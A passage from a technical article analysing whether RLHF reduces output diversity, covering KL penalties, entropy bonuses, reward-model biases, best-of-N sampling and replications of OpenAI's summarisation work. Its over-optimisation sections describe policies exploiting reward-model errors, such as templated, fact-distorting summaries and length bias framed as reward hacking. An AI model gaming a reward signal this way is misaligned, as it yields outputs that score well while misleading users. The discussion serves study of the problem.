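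If so, the finding is little evidence that opinions have been lost. A long recommendation of tea may be a trillion times less probable than a short recommendation of coffee because a long recommendation can be written in so many ways, and the total probability of recommending tea could still be high. The comparison also concerns the reference model, so it shows that one condition for preference collapse is common among individual strings, not that RLHF has made a model ignore minority views.

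### An entropy bonus that matches preferences

To find an objective that does match preferences, Xiao and colleagues start from the reward plus an unknown function R of the policy's own probability, and ask what R must be. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between responses gains nothing, which requires:

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

Here π stands for the policy's probability of y. Preference matching requires r(y) to equal log π plus a constant. Putting the two together gives R + π R′ = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π R, so integrating and dividing by π gives:

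R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ are constant when averaged over the policy's responses, so they don't affect training. The average of −log π is the entropy. The objective that matches preferences is therefore the average reward plus the entropy weighted by 1. The entropy bonus inside the summarisation models' KL penalty had a weight of 0.05.

In practice, this objective produced nonsense. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, so even if each has a low score, together they can take up much of the probability. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344 with this objective, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and the model had difficulty producing readable sentences. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15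 with this objective and 5.48 after standard RLHF.

They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text that the reference model gives a probability above a threshold, α, and kept the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They then measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. With β = 1 and α = 0.3, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The new method did better in all 18 combinations of model, α and β.

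Entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in all 18 combinations, even though the method was designed to add an entropy bonus. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and α = 0.3, it fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may steer the policy towards responses that are already probable. However, the average response also grew from 108 tokens to 254. The entropy figures are too small to be totals for whole responses, so they are presumably averages per token. If so, total entropy rose from about 113 to about 200, and whether the method made outputs more or less varied depends on whether one measures entropy per token or per response.

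The experiments are hard to apply to OpenAI's models for two reasons. At β = 1, standard RLHF barely changed the models. The reported KL divergence from the reference model was 0.01 or less. Even if that figure is per token, it comes to about 1 for a whole response, compared with 14 for the larger summarisation model. At β = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues set the target by dividing the reward by β, so the policy was meant to match exaggerated preferences, with a 51/49 split among labellers becoming a target of 60/40.

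### Is the objective designed to collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that the usual objective often has no diverse solution. If they are right, more computing power, better data and better optimisation would not help in those cases, because even a perfect optimiser would reach the narrow solution.

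Their argument rests on the ratio formula above. When two responses are equally probable under the reference model, a small difference in reward leads to an exponentially large difference in probability. In their example, a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, a common setting in recent work on reasoning models, makes the better response more than 10^43 times as probable. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio between them stays what it was under the reference model, however small β is, so training never promotes a rare correct answer relative to an equally rewarded common one.

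When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which response the policy favours. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, the more common of two good options had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the policy will switch from the common option to the rare one once β drops below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

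The mathematics is sound, but the argument doesn't fully support the title. When rewards are equal, training preserves any imbalance already in the reference model, so if that model produced twenty good answers equally often, the trained model would too. The objective itself causes narrowing only when rewards are unequal, and the amount depends on β and on how close the rewards are.

**Forward and reverse KL.** A KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

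GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting models that are too simple. If one has to fit a single bell curve to data with two humps, minimising reverse KL picks one hump, and minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both. A flexible model can fit both humps either way. What matters, they say, is which distribution the objective defines as best. With a forward KL penalty, that distribution is:

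π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This formula can also produce a lopsided distribution, and the paper concludes that the type of KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

Applying both formulas to the earlier example, with two equally likely responses and β = 0.05, shows that the type still makes a considerable difference:

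| Labellers' preference | Optimum with reverse KL | Optimum with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 69/31 | 68/32 |
| 55/45 | 98/2 | 89/11 |
| 60/40 | 99.97/0.03 | 94/6 |

With reverse KL, the less popular response's share shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward grows, while with forward KL it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the gap. Forward KL can still concentrate probability heavily. At β = 0.001, it would leave the less popular response in the 60/40 case with only 0.1%. It also protects bad responses as well as good ones. Still, the choice of divergence matters at moderate values of β. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) likewise argues that a well-chosen divergence helps keep reasoning models diverse when they train on automatically checked answers.

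Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe a case in which the textbook labels for the two KL directions are misleading. They study a model with an old behaviour and a new one, and let training adjust the share of each. Minimising forward KL on examples of the new behaviour alone, as SFT does, drives the old behaviour's share to zero. Minimising reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours keeps both. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the target matters more than the KL direction, although the second result assumes that the target includes the old behaviour. A reward that gives the old behaviour a low score would define a different target.

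**A remedy and its results.** GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the best policy is a varied one. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. Among the good responses, it picks as an anchor, z, the one most probable under the reference model. Every good response y then receives this reward instead of its own:

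r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels that model's imbalance. At β = 0.05, if two good responses have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rarer one gains 0.05 × log 9, or 0.11 points. The optimum is then an even split between the two. Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

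In one test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs across a range of β values collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs ended close to an even split.

The ordinary runs are a problem for the theory, though. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy should have kept the model's initial ratio between them. Most of the runs collapsed to 1, which was more likely at the start. If the others collapsed to 2, the model's initial preference cannot explain them. Something in the training process, rather than in the optimum, must have made the runs collapse to a single number.

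A second test is closer to InstructGPT's setting. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, then gave it open-ended questions and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 1. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare each response with others sampled for the same prompt, instead of using a value function as PPO does.

| Training | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct responses out of 10 |
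|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The ordinary algorithms made wording more varied but reduced embedding distance. They barely changed the number of distinct responses (standard error about 0.25). This is hardly a collapse, so real training can end far from the theoretical optimum. MARA with forward KL gave the most distinct responses and the highest score from a reward model not used in training, 1.60 against 1.28 for RLOO. MARA with reverse KL had the lowest embedding distance.

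MARA also works on exact strings. A long response may be 10^30 times less probable than the anchor merely because of its length, which at β = 0.05 would give it a bonus of about 3.5 points. An odd response could receive the same kind of bonus if the reward model wrongly scored it above the threshold.

### How sampling reinforces what is already frequent

The policy learns only from responses that it happens to produce, so common responses get more updates than rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this alone can cause collapse. They consider a simplified policy that picks from a list of outcomes, with one adjustable number for each. If training follows the average reward smoothly uphill, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at this rate:

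d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability, and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward.

Suppose a policy gives outcome A a probability of 60%, and B and C 20% each. A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. A's update is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while B's is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A's lead over B therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward. If the updates continue until C has dropped to 1%, A has about 90% and B about 9%, so A has gone from three times as likely as B to about ten times as likely.

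In Sinha and colleagues' equation, if every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the expected change. The equation therefore doesn't fully support their claim that this feedback makes collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal. The feedback can only take probability from worse outcomes, so it slows down as they disappear.

Chance can concentrate probability further. When PPO's value function underestimates the reward, training makes whichever response the policy sampled more probable. These errors favour no response on average, but a response that becomes rare by chance is seldom sampled again, so it has few opportunities to recover, much as gene variants die out by chance in small populations. This would explain how runs of the 1-or-2 task could converge on either number.

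A KL penalty counteracts both processes by pulling the ratio between equally good responses back towards its value under the reference model. The pull is slight when β is small. With β = 0.05, if A has become three times as common relative to B as it was at the start, the penalty gives B an advantage of 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055 points. Unlike the simplified policy, a language model has no separate number for each response, so reinforcing one summary also raises the probability of similar ones. This could either spread the effect or soften it.

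Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward. Thirty-five routes led to the first end point and seven to the second. Under GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy found both early in training but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among the 42 routes would have led there 83% of the time, so the number of routes explains only part of the result. By analogy, a point that a model can phrase in many ways may crowd out an equally good point that has fewer phrasings.

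Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome appeared among the latest samples. They tested this correction on Gemma-3 4B, an open language model, using puzzles with a known set of equally correct answers. On puzzles about cause and effect, the share of correct answers that the model found across repeated samples rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with the correction. On puzzles about reconstructing a stack of blocks from above, it rose from 32% to 90%. This is good evidence that frequency weighting matters in language models too. However, the correction requires counting repeats, which is difficult with summaries and stories because they rarely match word for word. Sinha and colleagues also note that it does not directly apply to algorithms with a learned value function, such as PPO.

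### Best-of-N as a comparison

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. There are no repeated updates, so effects cannot compound from one update to the next, and there is a firm limit on how far the output distribution can move from that of the reference model.

To find the limit, rank all the reference model's responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of N samples lands at position u with density N u^(N−1). If there are no ties, the KL divergence from the reference model is the average of the log of that density, which works out as:

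KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence for best-of-16 sampling is at most 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is lower when there are few possible responses, because several of the 16 samples are often identical. The larger summarisation model reached 14 nats. Best-of-16 cannot make any response more than 16 times as probable as it was, because each of the 16 draws has only the original chance of producing it.

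A small divergence does not guarantee variety, though. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, best-of-16 returns the lower-scoring one only if all sixteen draws produce it, which happens once in 65,536 tries. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a 51/49 preference has the same effect as a 99/1 preference. Here best-of-16 narrows the output more than the RLHF optimum at β = 0.05, which was 69/31, although its KL divergence is only 0.69.

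Probability concentrates much less when the reference model has many good options. If the model could produce 1,000 equally likely summaries with different scores, best-of-16 would leave about 160 effective summaries. N would have to be in the hundreds to leave only a handful.

Best-of-N also raises the score by nearly as much as is possible for how far it moves from the original policy. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 samples scores, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The most that any policy could gain at the same divergence, 1.84, is 1.92 standard deviations. The drawback is that best-of-16 has to generate sixteen responses for every one that the user sees.

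## What do reward models learn to prefer?

When β is small, a slight difference in score becomes a large difference in probability. Some score differences reflect quality, but others come from disagreement among raters, a preference for familiar or longer text, or mistakes in the reward model.

### One score for many raters

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF assumes a single number can express what people want from a response, and that a neural network can approximate that number. The number can show how strongly raters favour one response over another on average, but not which raters favoured it or why.

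Raters disagreed fairly often in both of OpenAI's projects, though less than the 50% of the time expected if they had chosen at random. On summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and a separate group who produced none of the data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

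An agreement rate of 73% could mean that raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or that they all agree on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. The rate also doesn't separate differences in taste from carelessness. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many disagreements were oversights, although some researchers may have simply conformed during the discussion.

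Some disagreements between labellers come from different priorities. In one Reddit post, a woman dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary covered her worries about the dress and her bridesmaids, but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it is not typical.

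Suppose 60% of raters like brief summaries, 40% like detailed ones, and everyone picks their favoured style 90% of the time. Brief summaries then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of comparisons, so an accurate reward model scores them log(58/42), or 0.32 points, higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater mildly preferred brevity, choosing it 58% of the time. A model that always wrote briefly would not disappoint anyone much if the preference were mild and shared, but with split raters it would give two fifths of readers a style they nearly always reject. The optimal policy at β = 0.05 is the same in both cases and writes a detailed summary about once in 640 tries.

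The scores do not always follow the majority, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose the example also includes a long-winded style, and raters always follow their group's ranking. The 60% rank the styles brief, detailed, long-winded, and the 40% rank them detailed, long-winded, brief. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, brief summaries win 60% of theirs and detailed ones win 70%, because nobody prefers the long-winded style to the detailed one. The best-fitting scores put detailed summaries 0.31 points ahead of brief ones, which implies that 58% of raters prefer detail, even though 60% prefer brevity.

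The winning style can depend on which alternatives the labellers saw. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare. They also usually collected only one label per comparison, so the data rarely show how labellers split on a given pair. The reward model must estimate the split from similar pairs.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

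If raters tend to favour responses that are already common, training will concentrate the model's outputs around those responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They base the idea on findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Because the bias would be in the human judgements, even a reward model that captured those judgements perfectly would reproduce it.

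Zhang and colleagues write the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true measures how well the response does its job, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is an error term that depends only on the prompt.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the response with the higher per-token probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its relative typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. Using all 28,283 pairs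 and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

The correlation is clear, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict than an equally correct but muddled one, so some of the estimated bias is probably a justified preference for better writing.

The consequence for training follows from the optimal-policy formula, π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the biased reward gives:

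π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(α log π_ref(y)/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The middle factor equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. When α equals β, the power is 2, and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 25/38, 9/38 and 4/38, or about 66%, 24% and 11%. The effective number of responses falls from 2.8 to 2.3.

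Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two 100-token responses, a difference of 0.01 in the average is a difference of 1 in the total, so their α of 0.57 must be divided by 100, giving 0.0057. With β at 0.05, the power is then 1.11, and the probabilities of the three responses change from 50/30/20% to 52/29/19%. Without the conversion, the power would be 12.4 and the most common response would take 99.8% of the probability. The measured bias may therefore sharpen the distribution far less than the unconverted α would imply.

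### Typicality in the summarisation data

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often base models give the human-preferred response the higher probability, using 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. Agreement was lowest on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons, where five base models favoured the preferred response 51.6% to 56.4% of the time. On the other three datasets, agreement ranged from 56% to 62%, although GPT-4 rather than people had judged one of them.

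An appendix by Stiennon and colleagues allows a closer test because it uses log-probability under their own supervised models, one of which was the reference for the KL penalty. Labellers always compared two summaries generated by the same model at the same temperature.

Length complicates the results. Each extra token lowers a summary's total probability, so on Reddit posts the more probable summary was the longer one only 26% to 30% of the time. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries. The last column below shows an estimate of how often labellers would prefer the more probable summary if length were the only link between their preferences and log-probability.

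| Source of both summaries | Labellers chose the more probable one | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 61.9% (±2.1) | 48% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 54.3% (±1.2) | 47% |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 47.3% (±2.2) | 48% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 47.6% (±1.4) | 47% |

When supervised models summarised Reddit posts, labellers favoured the more probable summaries, especially those from the smaller model. They showed no such preference among the RLHF model's summaries. One likely reason is that an improbable summary from a weak model is often a bad one, and once RLHF has removed most of the bad summaries, log-probability no longer helps to predict what people like. Or the RLHF model's summaries may differ too little in typicality for labellers to show a preference.

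The 6.7B reward model preferred the summary with the higher log-probability 54.5% of the time when the summaries came from the 6.7B supervised model, but only 44.7% of the time when they came from the RLHF model. Typicality bias could therefore have sharpened the distribution early in training. Later, the reward model slightly favoured less probable summaries, mostly because they were longer. This corresponds to a negative α, which flattens the distribution under the same formula. Typicality bias therefore looks like a minor cause of narrowing for summaries. It could matter more for requests such as stories and jokes, where many answers are about equally good and a slight preference for the familiar can decide between them.

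Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training on preferences teaches models to prefer predictable text. They used two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. With length held fixed, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, though the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length. The judges were neither human raters nor reward models, so the study provides little evidence about typicality bias in people.

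### Length and stock phrases

The summarisation reward model had a length bias too. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other labellers to compare the versions. When the edits shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The appendix gives a smaller gap, 76.2% against 66.0%. When the edits lengthened the summary, the rates were 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model, so the bias was almost entirely against improvements that shortened the summary.

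Reward models' preference for longer outputs comes partly from human judgements. Labellers chose the longer of two summaries from the 6.7B supervised model 57% of the time, and the reward model did so 60% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a consistent but modest length bias in human preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats length bias as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score without doing what people wanted.

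Despite the bias, summary lengths stayed almost as varied after RLHF. On news articles, the 6.7B supervised model's summaries averaged 127 characters with a standard deviation of 31. The RLHF model's averaged 175, more than a third longer, with a standard deviation of 30. Short summaries became rare, since a summary of the old average length is now 1.6 standard deviations below the new average. A measure of spread would barely show this loss for readers who prefer short summaries.

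A reward model can also favour a particular phrase. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually want advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where such a question often belongs. The 6.7B model also preferred a post's title written twice to the title written once in 42% of cases.

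If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with a stock phrase, the policy can add that phrase to every response, which could reduce across-input diversity. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Over-optimisation

Faults like these matter more the harder one optimises. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the responses start to get worse. To find that point, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different β, against an earlier 1.3B reward model, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and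 eventually the actual and predicted preferences moved in opposite directions.

The samples from the policy at a KL divergence of about 250 that share the phrase "negatively effecting" follow a template. Summaries about a gymnastics hobby, an idle employee, a broken fridge and a job search all describe someone who "stubbornly postponees" something. Most then mention a rejected compromise, followed by three question marks, a claim about harm to two areas of life, the misspelling "thoght", and a plea for change. The template also distorts the facts. One poster's own summary described a girlfriend as secretive about her social media, but the policy's summary said she was "obsessively snooping". A plausible explanation is that good summaries of relationship posts often include conflict and a request for help, and the policy learned to include both whatever the post said.

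These summaries are repetitive but very unlike the supervised model's typical output. If a summary is about 50 tokens long, a divergence of 250 nats means that each token is on average about 150 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. The reward model's errors pulled the policy towards text that the supervised model would almost never produce, rather than towards its common outputs, as typicality bias would.

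Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so InstructGPT's 6B reward model stood in for the human raters. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs to train and validate smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against those. Under reinforcement learning, the score from the 6B model followed:

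R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results. Larger policies did not over-optimise more.

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to InstructGPT's training partly to limit over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the 6B model's score was about the same with or without it, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

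They also considered whether random error could explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. As the score rises, quality then also rises, on average by half as much. A fall in quality must therefore have another cause, such as systematic errors on text unlike the training data.

More recent work adds an estimate of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most:

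σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation gains nothing and risks harm. In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

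For the summarisation project's 64,832 comparisons, the logarithm in the bound is 11.8 if p is 1, and 7.2 if p is 1%. The final summarisation models had KL divergences of 14 and 18, and the over-optimised one about 250. The comparison is rough, because the theory assumes responses are independent and PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Still, doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the logarithm, so heavy optimisation becomes safe only slowly as more labels are collected. Training new reward models on fresh feedback also slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

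Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in output quality with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

### Lower quality and lower variety

Poor quality and low variety are separate problems, although over-optimised text is often repetitive as well as poor. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the difference. A reference model produces a good response 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus a mistaken bonus, here set at 0.4, for a feature that only the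 poor response has. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Average quality | Effective responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.47 | 1.5 |

Compared with the reference model, quality is slightly higher at β = 0.05 and much lower at β = 0.02, while variety is lower at both. Someone who chose β by asking raters which outputs they liked best would avoid the large drop in quality but still lose some variety. OpenAI's teams tuned their models largely by such ratings.

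A policy could also become worse and more varied at once if the reward model mistakenly gave many different kinds of bad response the same bonus. The over-optimised Reddit summaries clearly got worse, but they became more alike across posts. Stiennon and colleagues print only one such summary per post, so the samples don't show whether repeated summaries of a single post also became more alike.

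## Did RLHF reduce diversity on the summarisation task?

The most direct test comes from Kirk and colleagues, who rebuilt the 2020 pipeline by training LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that OpenAI had released. They compared the model's summaries after SFT with those after RLHF. RLHF made repeated summaries of the same post much more alike, but summaries of different posts only slightly more alike.

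### How close was the rebuild?

The SFT step used 116,722 posts with their posters' summaries, and the reward model learned from the released comparisons. PPO then trained the policy on batches of 256 summaries, with β set to 0.05, as in 2020. Training converged after about 250 batches, or 64,000 summaries, which is roughly one for every two training posts.

In the diversity test, each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts it had not trained on. Any narrowing must therefore come from general changes in how the model writes rather than from practice on those posts.

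The rebuild differs from the original in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the value function, and started the value function as a copy of the reward model. Kirk and colleagues used one network for both, with a new, randomly initialised output layer for the value estimates. During training, they kept the first 80% of the layers fixed, along with the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. They also used LLaMA in place of OpenAI's unreleased base models.

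These changes save a lot of computing, but they could affect diversity. A randomly initialised value function gives poor estimates early in training, and these errors can concentrate probability by chance. The rebuild may therefore narrow outputs more than OpenAI's training did. But OpenAI's policies trained on a million summaries, many more than the rebuild needed to converge. The direction of the result probably carries over to the 2020 models, but its size may not.

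### Sixteen summaries of one post

The LLaMA results appear in charts without printed values, so the scores here are approximate. On EAD, which measures variety in wording, the per-input score was about 0.8 for SFT and 0.4 for RLHF. Embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, was between 0.4 and 0.5 for SFT and between 0.2 and 0.3 for RLHF.

For a small set of short texts, EAD is close to the share of word sequences that are not repeats. Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, and sixteen summaries with no phrase in common would score close to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is like going from about thirteen summaries' worth of new wording, out of sixteen, to six or seven. That is a large loss, but the summaries were still far from identical.

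The entailment score barely changed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the models are "similarly diverse" in a logical sense, but the measure may be insensitive. All the models scored about 0.90, both on sixteen summaries of the same post and on a pool of summaries of 500 different posts. Since the measure does not distinguish between those two sets, it is unlikely to detect a subtler change caused by training.

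Some of the lost variety probably consisted of errors. At temperature 1, an SFT model regularly samples unlikely tokens, and some of these lead to mistakes or nonsense. The study measured diversity across all the summaries without separating out the good ones, so its results don't show how many different accurate summaries disappeared.

### Summaries of different posts

Across inputs, the LLaMA models differed very little in diversity. Their EAD scores were all close to 0.86 and their embedding distances close to 0.76, and RLHF scored at most a few hundredths below SFT.

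Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe this small drop as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs, meaning that an RLHF model drifts towards a particular style or kind of content whatever the prompt. The drop is consistent with that idea, but it could also occur because the model stops imitating the jokes, asides and pleas for help in Reddit posters' own summaries. Summaries that keep to the facts of each post will sound more uniform even if the model doesn't drift towards any particular subject.

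### The same test on five more models

The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of open base models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each size on three different halves of the data (short posts, posts with more negative sentiment, and posts from r/relationships) and averaged the results. The paper gives these scores in tables. In each cell below, the first number is for SFT and the second is for RLHF.

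| Model size | EAD, per input | Embedding distance, per input | Embedding distance, across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Per-input diversity falls far more than it does for LLaMA. The 6.7B model's EAD score of 0.07 is almost exactly what sixteen identical summaries would get, and its embedding distance of 0.06 is consistent with near-identical outputs. The model in effect produced one summary per post, which is mode collapse.

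Yet the same model was as diverse across inputs as the SFT model, with equal scores for wording (0.87), meaning (0.73) and entailment (0.32). It wrote a different summary for each post, but repeated that summary when sampled again on the same post. The evidence for collapse across inputs is weak, because only the smallest model showed a large drop and the largest showed none.

For OPT, the per-input entailment measure did fall, from 0.06 to −1.54 at 6.7B and by more than 1 at every other size. The OPT scores range from below −1 to 0.38, while the LLaMA scores are all near 0.9, so the researchers probably calculated the measure differently in the two experiments. This is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of change for LLaMA.

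The results for the small OPT models also show that the narrowing cannot depend on the reward model having learned what people like. With most layers frozen, the 125M reward model agreed with the labellers' choices 48.2% of the time and the 350M one 49.8%, no better than chance, yet RLHF still cut embedding distance by about 70% or more at both sizes. These reward models may have consistently given higher scores to certain kinds of summary, such as longer ones, and a policy can concentrate on whatever scores highest even if the scores don't reflect what people like. Or the PPO updates may have narrowed the policy more or less regardless of the scores.

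### What does best-of-16 show about the reward model?

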